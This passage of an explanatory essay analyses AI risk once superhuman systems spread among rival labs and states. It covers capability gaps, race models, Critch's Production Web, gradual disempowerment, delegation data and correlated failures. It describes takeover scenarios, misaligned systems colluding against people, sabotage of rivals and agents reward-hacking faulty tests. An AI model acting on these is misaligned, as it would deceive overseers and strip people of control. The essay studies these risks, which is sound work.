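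Critch and Krueger conclude that there will probably be incentives to increase the number of systems or owners "soon after" somebody gains effective control of one powerful system. They don't say how soon, and an incentive may not be enough. A company might make more money by renting out its system than by selling copies, and a government might keep the technology secret. But the incentives grow as the system becomes more useful, and resisting all of them for decades would take deliberate, continuing effort. Controlling the first system could therefore lead fairly directly to the spread of such systems.

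### How large the gaps are in 2026

Public measurements suggest the leading laboratories are very close in capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, scored OpenAI's best model at 159 on an index that combines many tests. Google's scored about 157, Anthropic's 156 and Meta's 155, and the margins of error overlapped. On the same index, an eight-point gap between closed and downloadable models corresponded to about four months. If points convert evenly into time, the four companies were within roughly two months of each other.

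Estimates of the gap between the United States and China disagree more. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the two countries' top models as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) reports its figure for March 2026 as an American lead of 2.7%. Epoch AI's figure is a delay, while Stanford HAI's is a difference in scores. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so the findings are less contradictory than they look.

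The Chinese company Moonshot AI released a large model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests Moonshot published. That is a strong result, though Moonshot chose which tests to publish.

The third gap is between closed models, which a company runs on its own machines, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI has measured this gap repeatedly, most recently in its *Open-weight models* pages. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have done the same. Both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

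| What the test covers | Date | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General ability, Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General ability, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General ability of GLM-5.2, CAISI | June 2026 release | About 6 months |
| Hacking ability of GLM-5.2, AISI | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
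| Hacking ability, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The figures don't show a clear trend. AISI's measured gap in hacking was six to ten months for earlier models and had since narrowed, while Epoch's gap in general capability widened slightly. The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private figure may be the better guide.

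All these lags measure how long ago closed models reached the level open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach the level of today's best closed models. When GLM-5.2 appeared, it scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model already scored 60, as yaroslavvb (2026) pointed out in *How far behind is open-source AI?* CAISI likewise judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker at hacking than the strongest closed American models, even though it matched one from February.

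The order of events depends most on the shortest gap between independent developers. If today's pattern lasted, another American laboratory would probably build the second superhuman system within a few months of the first. Chinese and open-weight developers would then spread such systems further. Catastrophe would come first only if a system could take over within weeks or a few months, or if the leading developer pulled away from its closest competitors during the takeoff.

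Unreleased systems could make the real gap between laboratories considerably larger or smaller than public scores suggest. Epoch's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, but has no score for it. Suppose one laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in June, while its rival finishes an equally good one in September and releases it in October. The public gap is four months, but the real gap is eight. If the rival had finished in February and still released in October, the real gap would be one month. Public scores would be the same in both cases. They also don't measure how much a company's best internal system speeds up its research, which is the advantage most likely to make a lead grow.

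### How rivals' choices change the order

A developer can also choose to use its lead for safety work. If a company with a six-month lead pauses for five months to do this, it has one month left. The work may make its system less likely to cause an early catastrophe, but the delay leaves less time before rivals have superhuman systems too. Whether a leader would pause depends on what it expects its rivals to do.

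*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a pessimistic answer. In its model, two players decide whether to deploy AGI first. Let V be the value of an aligned system, π the probability that the system is aligned, D the damage to each player if it isn't, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

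The term for catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. Suppose V is 25, π is 80%, D is 100 and I is 10. The expected value is −10 for deploying first and −20 for coming second. Each player would rather deploy, although both would be better off if nobody did. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* calls the conditions that produce this result the "suicide region".

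The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that a player can't prevent deployment by waiting, because its rival will go ahead with the same chance of disaster. The second is that the loser gets nothing, which requires the first system to bring lasting dominance. If the players would share the benefits equally, neither has any reason to rush in the model. Reliable monitoring lets a leader take more time when it sees that its rival is years behind, but a rival that sees the leader about to finish may deploy an unsafe system in self-defense.

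*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, using a model in which caution reduces the danger. Two states each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and still wins causes none. The result depends on the capability gap between the states, the size of the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and how bad losing control would be relative to the value of a safe victory.

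When the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is low, the formulas give two thresholds. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both states race. Between 1.6 and about 8.9 times, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. Extinction could easily be more than nine times as bad as victory is good, but governments may still race if they don't believe the danger is that great.

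The order is most likely to change when one state is clearly ahead. The frontrunner may pause because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. This shortens the lead and might change which country builds the first system. Roussel and colleagues end their model when one state develops superintelligence, so it can't show what happens if the loser goes on to build its own. They acknowledge that this would affect both the states' choices and the risk.

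Rivals could also attack the leader's project before it finishes. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence based on this threat, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that sees a rival bidding for sole dominance through AI would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating to strikes on data centers if necessary. Because every major power could do this, none could expect to finish far ahead of the others.

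If the threat of sabotage works, it makes a long national lead unlikely. Governments might all hold back, which would delay superhuman systems altogether, or they might advance at a similar pace, in which case the systems would spread first. The threat does much less to stop one company from getting far ahead of others in the same country, since a government is unlikely to attack its own data centers to help a company that is behind. Sabotage also takes time. If a rival's spies need four months to recognize a dangerous project and its hackers need another two weeks to disrupt it, sabotage could stop a year-long effort to build a superhuman system, but it would come too late to stop one that already exists in secret and needs six weeks to become unstoppable.

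## How competition could cause catastrophe after the spread

Once several companies or states run superhuman systems, people could lose control of the future without any one system seizing power. Suppose two freight companies compete for the same contracts. One has a manager approve each deal, which takes a day. The other lets its AI sign deals in a second and wins the customers. The slower company must then let its own AI sign deals or go out of business.

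If the same thing happens with investment, hiring and defense, people no longer make most of the important decisions. Eventually they can't take back control, because shutting the systems down would cut off their food and electricity. This can happen without any system malfunctioning or anyone wanting the result.

The argument is about decisions more than tasks. A company whose AI drafts all its contracts still decides what it agrees to if someone there reads them and can refuse to sign.

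### The Production Web

The best-known story of this kind is the Production Web, from Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It unfolds in roughly eight stages:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which study a company's cash flow, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can run their staff directly.
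2. The software replaces managers in nearly every industry, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that automate less begin to fall behind.
3. Mostly automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities trade with one another at great speed. Together with robotic manufacturers, they form a network that can operate without any input from outside.
4. One of these companies builds an "engineer assistant" that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years, most companies in the network have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.
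5. Goods become plentiful and very cheap. The companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail.
6. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits get nowhere, because antitrust law looks for harm to consumers and consumers are doing very well.
7. Everyone finally agrees that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are well defended, and people depend on them for basic needs.
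8. The companies use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

The point of no return comes sometime before stage 7, but nobody notices it at the time, and nearly everything until then looks like good news.

The scenario begins with software well below superhuman level, so people could get used to delegating before any superhuman system exists. It counts as late risk if people could still reverse course until many companies had systems that outperformed humans at management, engineering and negotiation. If people became irreversibly dependent on weaker software, the point of no return would come before the spread, even though no superhuman system had caused it.

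### Why different versions end the same way

Critch wrote several versions of the story, changing who does what:

| Version | What companies automate first | What happens to the banks | Why governments don't stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | Management | The network stops using them | Auditors can't follow the money |
| 1b | Engineering | Same as 1a | Same as 1a |
| 1c | Management | Some automate themselves and keep the network's business | Strict countries fall behind, and a shutdown would mean civil war |

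Regulators do better in version 1c. They make the companies report regularly on their spending and explain how their objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then have to follow or lose importance. Citizens ask for a shutdown, but to impose one, their governments would have to fight both the companies and the people who depend on them.

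Critch calls what these versions share a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, which is a process involving many agents that tends to play out regardless of which agents carry out which steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if somebody wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it is agent-agnostic because anybody can walk at the front.

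A robust process usually has a control loop that corrects departures from its course. In the Production Web, the loop is competition, since a company that slows down loses business to companies that don't. Repairing or closing one company therefore changes little, because another takes over its work. Critch recommends giving individual AI systems strong preferences against sidelining people, but thinks reducing the competitive pressure is arguably just as necessary. By analogy, he says it may be easier to talk a whole group out of going to a restaurant than to talk one person out of it.

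Three stories by Critch illustrate this idea, but they can't show that real economies work this way. Each assumes that automation stays profitable and that governments never agree to limit it. Critch also notes that competition has sometimes pushed companies toward higher safety standards, and that some agent-agnostic processes protect people.

### The fast version

Catastrophe after the spread could also come quickly. In version 1d, a fictional company called CoinMart releases a digital currency and free software for automated bargaining. Developers use the software to build decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which make deals and earn money without human managers.

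There are dozens of DAOs by day 60. By day 150 they have arrangements with almost every major company, partly because some run anonymous news sites that leak damaging information at useful moments. Within six months, mining and construction companies are building well-defended facilities for them. One DAO then starts giving away houses, and by the end of the year it is building 100,000 a day. Homeowners who might have pressed for regulation get free cars and yachts.

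Early in the second year, a DAO persuades every nuclear power to disarm, partly by threatening some of their leaders with lethal drones. Three DAOs then begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five others a day until its resources run out. With unlimited resources, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. People run out of land, water and air, as in the slower versions.

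Critch thinks self-copying factories may be more likely with many competitors than with one dominant system, because competition selects for whoever produces fastest. But this version is a weaker example of a catastrophe without a culprit, because its organizations manipulate the news, threaten heads of state and divide up the planet, which is close to an ordinary AI takeover by several misaligned systems.

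### A machine economy that outgrows the human one

By 2024 Critch was emphasizing a different cause, some people's willingness to accept human extinction. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* divides industries into two groups. The machine economy builds and maintains machines, and includes mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight. The human economy serves people rather than machines, and includes healthcare, farming, education and entertainment. The machine economy could continue after humans died out, since mines, for example, could still supply robots. Critch fears that it will become self-sufficient and grow while the human economy shrinks.

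Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes, an attitude he calls successionism. Some would be angry at humanity's record, while others would think of AI as humanity's children or care only about a short-term goal. They could work together without agreeing on a reason or even stating one. He expects this minority to gain power as the economy changes, until it dies out too.

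His evidence comes from conversations with hundreds of colleagues, not a survey. Based on these, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, feel okay about causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. However, it is much easier to say in conversation that humanity deserves replacing than to act on it.

This minority is why Critch doesn't think obedient AI would solve the problem. If a user is happy to turn farmland into data centers, an obedient system will help. Even if every AI followed instructions perfectly, people would have no protection from what others told their AI to do. Critch's remedy is to keep the industries that serve people rich and politically influential, so that they lobby for humanity as an interest group.

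Readers raised two good objections in the comments on *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. The first was that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose extinction, so the hard part would be agreeing that it was coming and how to respond, and AI could help with both in the years available. The second was that human-serving industries couldn't keep their political influence without some power to enforce it. Critch answered that, almost by definition, humans must keep some economic or political power over machines to avoid extinction. This is true but mostly restates the problem.

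### Whether a company with aligned AI could compete

Christiano made a more basic objection to the Production Web in a 2021 exchange with Critch. He argued that a company whose AI works for its shareholders can still automate everything, join the network, bargain at full speed and reinvest nearly all its profits. Competition forces it to produce efficiently but doesn't determine what its owners eventually do with the proceeds. If food or oxygen ran short, an aligned AI would work as hard to secure them as other systems work to build factories, and it would warn the board that disaster was coming. Christiano concluded that the companies in the story must be running misaligned AI, which is the usual technical problem rather than a new one.

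Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his account, an AI chief executive starts out meeting regularly with the board, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them. The AI might warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead because rival boards are doing the same. Every board would prefer that they all slow down, but they never reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. The company drifts away from what its owners want, even though the AI has followed instructions throughout.

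Christiano thought this AI was plainly misaligned. An assistant that keeps its employer happy from day to day while moving further from what the employer really wants is a standard example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. They disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch called a system fairly well aligned if frequent checks kept it on course, whereas Christiano wanted it to stay on course between checks.

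Christiano and Critch disagree mainly about how much a company loses by continuing to serve people. Christiano thinks it loses very little once AI is aligned. In his example, an investor saves 95% in a world where the average is 99%, and the investor's share of the economy falls by only about half while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (If everyone earns the same return and saves out of income, the fall is nearer a third, which helps his case.) Critch agrees that the long-run loss is tiny, but he thinks ignoring human values could bring a large advantage in the early years, before anyone has agreed to limit the race.

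How much caution slows a company's growth matters a great deal. Suppose a careless company and a careful one start at the same size, and the careless one grows 21% a year while the careful one grows 20%. After twenty years, the careful company is still 85% as large as its rival. If the rates are 20% and 10% instead, it is only 18% as large. Christiano expects a gap closer to the first case, while Critch fears one closer to the second.

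Critch also argued that competitors can agree more easily on a simple goal like more production than on human values, which are hard to spell out. The parts of rival companies or countries that focus on production might therefore cooperate well with one another and outgrow everything else. Christiano asked why American and Chinese widget makers would share their methods, when a company that gives away its insights does worse than one that sells them. Critch suggested that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained. But aligned companies could make the same deal, so this doesn't explain why aligned companies would lose.

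Another participant thought governments would step in. A few countries control most of the world economy, and they have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers told these countries' leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them, the leaders would have the motive and the power to stop it.

Christiano's objection works against the Production Web as written, since the story never shows a well-aligned AI making a decision that betrays its owners. Critch's worry still applies to AI that is mostly reliable but needs regular, expensive supervision. Even a complete answer to Critch would show only that the people the AI works for are safe. Shareholders could do well while people who own nothing lose their jobs and influence.

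### How the economy, culture and the state could stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument from companies to society as a whole. They think institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy but, more importantly, because institutions need people to function. AI could remove that need even if its abilities improve gradually and no system seeks power.

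For more than a century, about 60% of US national income has gone to pay for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies make what people want because people can pay for it. If AI does the work instead, people have less to spend and less influence over what companies produce.

In a mild version, people remain comfortable while their share of the economy shrinks toward zero. In a severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues give a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so if the model is right, rising wages wouldn't be much reassurance.

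Culture has depended on people in a similar way. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them, which limited how much harm it could do. AI systems can create, spread and respond to ideas themselves, so an ideology hostile to people might survive without human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early and mostly harmless example in Sydney, the volatile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, and the posts ended up in later training data. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behavior in models from other companies.

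Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even people in a dictatorship some leverage. Governments that live off oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, citizens would lose their financial leverage, and there would be no human officers to refuse an order to attack a crowd. Elections might continue, but with politicians relying on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean.

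Attempts to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would deal with poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them. Letting the government protect culture from AI would give it more control over what people read and believe. Giving voters more power would help only if AI hadn't already shaped their opinions. Companies that profit from automation could also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

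These links are plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how strong they are. More automation isn't an existential catastrophe as long as people can still regain their influence. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people could keep their formal authority even after permanently losing their influence.

### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, argues that a few people would stay in charge as long as AI is aligned. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could push them down to subsistence, and governments could tax whatever was left. Most people own little capital, so the likely result is an extreme concentration of power. Its rough guess is that a world in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is about ten times less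 likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Only dozens of people head the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. Truthful AI advisers could warn these leaders that they were about to lose control, and the leaders would have good reason to cooperate because they deal with one another repeatedly. It is hard to see why they would compete so fiercely that they all lost.

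Kulveit and colleagues warn that ownership may not protect people's power, citing England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is imperfect because those landowners had no superhuman systems managing their investments. But even if such systems let a few dozen owners keep control permanently, nobody else could regain a say, and humanity as a whole would arguably have lost its ability to shape its future.

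Another objection is that gradual disempowerment depends on AI staying only slightly misaligned for a long time. Meanwhile, millions of AI systems would be working on alignment, many times faster than people. They would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be misaligned enough to sabotage the work. A slow process would also give people time to understand it and respond. Kulveit and colleagues are less hopeful about the response because limits on AI cost money. The more they cost, the more companies will try to evade them, and countries without limits may grow faster.

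The notes also describe the case their author finds most convincing, in which about twenty leading AI companies operate in several regions and hundreds of others adapt their models for particular customers. People prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Those who delegate most to AI get ahead of their neighbors and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, including that machines deserve to inherit the world. People who insist on truthful AI become a shrinking minority. A few dozen leaders might be able to agree to stop, but in this case millions of customers would have to change what they want.

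Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that stories of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out the protests, political movements and conflicts that might slow or reverse it. People also react to what they expect, so fear of AI could cause an upheaval before the technology itself does, just as a rumor can cause a run on a healthy bank.

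This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. But the resistance might fail, and a violent struggle over AI could also be disastrous. Kulveit and colleagues also anticipate some resistance, but expect companies and governments to use their growing power against it.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, offers the simpler reassurance that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. That holds only if elections continue to control what governments do, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

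### What people have handed over so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how its customers divide work with its Claude models, but these provide little information about the use of AI by corporate boards, ministries or armies.

Full delegation of ordinary tasks has not risen steadily. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which users delegated complete tasks had risen from 27% to 39%. The trend then reversed. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*, 52% of conversations in a November 2025 sample were collaborative, with users reviewing the work and making the final decisions, and 45% were automated. Anthropic's *economic index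 march 2026 report* (2026) found another slight increase in collaboration that February.

Data on AI agents, which can take actions such as running code or sending messages, come closer to measuring decisions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million such actions. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude itself made these classifications, and almost half the actions were in software engineering. The low share of irreversible actions is less reassuring here than it would be for a sudden takeover, because people could lose control gradually through many decisions that were each easy to undo.

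New users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking permission in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention even though they no longer approved every step.

Approving every step may not have given people much control anyway. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission requests, and a later experiment suggests that this isn't only because most requests are harmless. In that experiment, described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. They blocked it only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions,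 blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) explains that human review becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. The board Critch imagined stops meeting with its AI chief executive for much the same reason. The switch to auto mode appears to have made users safer as well as faster, so it seems sensible. Most of the early steps in the Production Web would probably look just as sensible.

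Users can still review commands themselves, though the test suggests that many would do it badly. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that automated review was better than constant requests for approval. But he noted that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent evidence for Anthropic's security claims.

People also hand over personal decisions to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that users might be forming false beliefs, letting the AI make their moral judgments or acting against their own values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In some of them, users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, and appeared to send the messages nearly unchanged.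 A few later regretted it, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although Sharma and colleagues aren't sure why. Users also gave these conversations a higher approval rate than average, which gives some reason to doubt that customers will keep AI working in their interests simply by choosing what they like. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams win business while their human members hand more and more of their judgment to the AI, important work could drift away from what people value even though people are still officially doing it.

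## Whether many superhuman systems restrain or multiply the danger

After superhuman systems spread to competing actors, a system that turned against people would face rivals about as capable as itself. The rivals might expose it or fight it off. But they might also be misaligned, and each added system is another that could go wrong. How much risk remains after the spread depends a good deal on which effect is larger.

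### One survivor or many

In *The Polarity Problem*, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask how many surviving AI systems people should hope for. They suppose that one system in ten is aligned. If a single system defeats all the others, it has a 10% chance of being aligned, whereas if a large number survive, about a tenth of them will be. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer the second outcome because people would then have some powerful allies instead of a 90% chance of having none.

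Allies with a tenth of the world's power could still lose to those who held the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein answer that people might keep some influence as part of a coalition, as small states do when they ally with larger ones. If two hostile blocs of AI systems each held 45% of the power, both would have reason to bargain with whoever held the remaining 10%. But the blocs could also settle with each other and divide that 10%.

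Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein see war as the main danger of having many systems. A conflict between AI systems could kill people who had nothing to do with it, even if many of the systems were aligned. They accept that if such conflict is likely enough, gambling on a single surviving system might be safer. People would find out once whether that system was aligned, whereas war between many systems could break out in any year. If the chance of war were 2% a year, the cumulative risk would take about 114 years to reach 90%, which is the chance of disaster with a single survivor. At 20% a year, it would take about ten years.

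The example also assumes that some systems will be aligned and others not. Developers train their systems in similar ways, so a method that fails for one may fail for nearly all of them. If so, people would be little more likely to have an aligned system if many systems survived than if only one did.

### The odds with ten systems

In a more hopeful case, ten superhuman systems each have a 10% chance of being misaligned. If their failures are independent, the probability that at least one is misaligned is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The probability that all ten are misaligned is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the systems are either all aligned or all misaligned, so both probabilities are 10%.

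The truth is probably in between. For the middle column below, we assume a 5% chance of a flaw that all ten systems share, plus separate failures that bring each system's total chance of failure to 10%.

| Misaligned systems needed for disaster | Independent failures | Half the risk shared | Perfect correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% | 45% | 10% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 7% | 6% | 10% |
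| 6 | 0.015% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 5% | 10% |

Whether many systems are safer than one depends on how many misaligned systems it takes to cause a disaster and how correlated their failures are. A single system would bring a 10% risk of disaster, so ten are safer if their combined risk is below 10%. If one misaligned system is enough for disaster, ten are far more dangerous than one unless they all fail together. If it takes a majority, ten are safer, and almost all the remaining risk comes from flaws they share.

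How many superhuman systems it would take to cause a catastrophe depends largely on what the systems can do to one another and to people. One might be enough if it could release a pandemic that nobody could stop in time. A system that had to win a war over factories and power stations would need to defeat the other systems or persuade them to join it.

How much the systems' flaws are correlated depends partly on how the systems spread. A rival that steals the leader's weights also gets their flaws, while one that trains its own system may avoid some of them. Present models give a rough idea of how much separately developed systems differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time,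 compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

Models from the same company had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which is a bad sign if the pattern continues as systems improve. Shared errors on exam questions don't show that models share bad goals, and some may come from badly worded questions. But the finding is a reason not to assume that ten companies' systems would fail independently.

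### Rivals as checks on one another

A misaligned system might protect people without caring about them. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, suggests that one AI system might block another's attempt to exterminate humanity because the extermination would benefit the other system more. Wu also argues that building enough power to resist domination usually takes less time than building enough to dominate. Each system would also have some reason to inform on the others, since this would weaken a competitor and earn people's trust. Such protection would last only as long as it suited the system providing it. In Wu's worst case, many AI systems enslave people and later leave them to famine and disease, although Wu thinks complete extermination is less likely than under a single system.

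Rivals also put a misaligned system under time pressure. A system with no competitors can wait until it is sure to win. Suppose a system with rivals has a 1% chance of defeating humanity today, and would then have to beat all the other AI systems in a contest that each is equally likely to win. If its chance against humanity doubles every year while the number of competitors grows by half, it should wait. If the number of competitors doubles while its chance against humanity grows by half, its prospects get worse every year, so it should attack now, even though it will almost certainly fail. People would much rather face an attack that is 99% likely to fail than one from a system that has waited until it can't lose. But a hundred attacks that are each 99% likely to fail would have about a 63% chance of including a success.

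People could also deliberately set AI systems to check one another. The Cold Takes blog post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* gives this as one reason for optimism. Some systems would criticize, supervise or even rewrite others, and human interests might win out even if no single system was safe. The post compares people to an eight-year-old who has to hire somebody to run a company and gets the candidates to criticize one another.

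Superhuman systems can restrain one another only if they don't collude. Collusion is harder when the systems have different histories and purposes, can't communicate freely, and each make a single decision instead of a long series. It is also harder among many systems if one defector is enough to make it fail. A developer can arrange most of these conditions inside its own data center, for example by training several critics separately, rewarding each for finding faults, and giving none of them a memory of earlier cases. Nobody would arrange the whole world economy this way. Competing companies' systems would negotiate with one another every day and remember past dealings. The case for relying on such checks is therefore stronger for one careful developer's systems than for a competitive market.

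Checks can also fail without collusion. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. The marker had made some of the same mistakes, so it marked them as correct.

Several independent developers may still catch more problems than one would. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an online essay, argues that a single organization would put fewer resources into searching its systems for deception than a field of competitors would. The essay adds that the organization would be a single point of failure, and that rival powers might launch a catastrophic attack to stop it from taking over. It acknowledges that a world of many systems also has problems, including the constant risk that one of them will attempt a takeover, and doesn't try to prove that such a world would be safer overall.

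### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate against people

People can lose power to many AI systems as surely as to one. Carlsmith compares this to the situation of chimpanzees, which have almost no say over what happens to them even though no single person or institution rules the world. He thinks the human position looks tenuous if nearly all the most capable systems seek power in misaligned ways and drive most scientific and economic growth, even if they compete fiercely with one another.

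Carlsmith also expects a misaligned system to face stronger opposition than it would today. People would probably have better tools for detecting dangerous behavior, and they would probably also have some AI systems that behave as intended in at least some settings. Other misaligned systems might fight or cooperate with it.

Two misaligned systems can cooperate even if their goals differ. Suppose each wants all the world's resources for its own purposes and expects people to shut it down sooner or later. They could remove people together and then flip a coin for the resources. Each would prefer a 50% chance of getting everything to a near-certainty of getting nothing. The rival systems in *AI 2027* reach a similar agreement.

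Keeping the bargain is harder than making it, because either system could gain by betraying the other just before the coin toss, and no court would be left to punish it. Both would know this in advance, so if people offered to keep an informer running, informing might look like the better option. Superhuman systems might solve this by inspecting each other's code or building a joint successor they both trust. People couldn't easily join such an agreement, because they can't inspect a superhuman system well enough to know whether it will keep the agreement.

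The bargaining argument shows that different goals alone won't stop misaligned systems from colluding, so anyone relying on AI systems to check one another has to explain why a system would gain by betraying the others. The argument doesn't establish the very strong claim that sufficiently intelligent systems will always collude, a belief that leads some people to dismiss such checks altogether.

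### Experiments with groups of AI agents

Experiments on present-day agents can test parts of this argument. In the most detailed study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) examined whether cheating spreads between agents. The study consisted of 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. About four fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

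Each agent had to solve a programming problem and could test its code before submitting it. One of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. An agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. It could also cheat, for instance by writing code that recognized the test and returned the answer it wanted, which the instructions forbade. In the team experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. These are some of the results for gpt-5.6-luna:

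| What the agent had in view | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only the problem, working alone | 7% |
| Teammates' honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

At these rates, ten agents working separately would all cheat about three times in a trillion. If all ten had seen an accepted cheat, and each then decided independently, they would all cheat 54% of the time. So even if systems fail independently when developers release them, they may stop doing so once they can see one another's work.

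Cheating began without anyone introducing it. In teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

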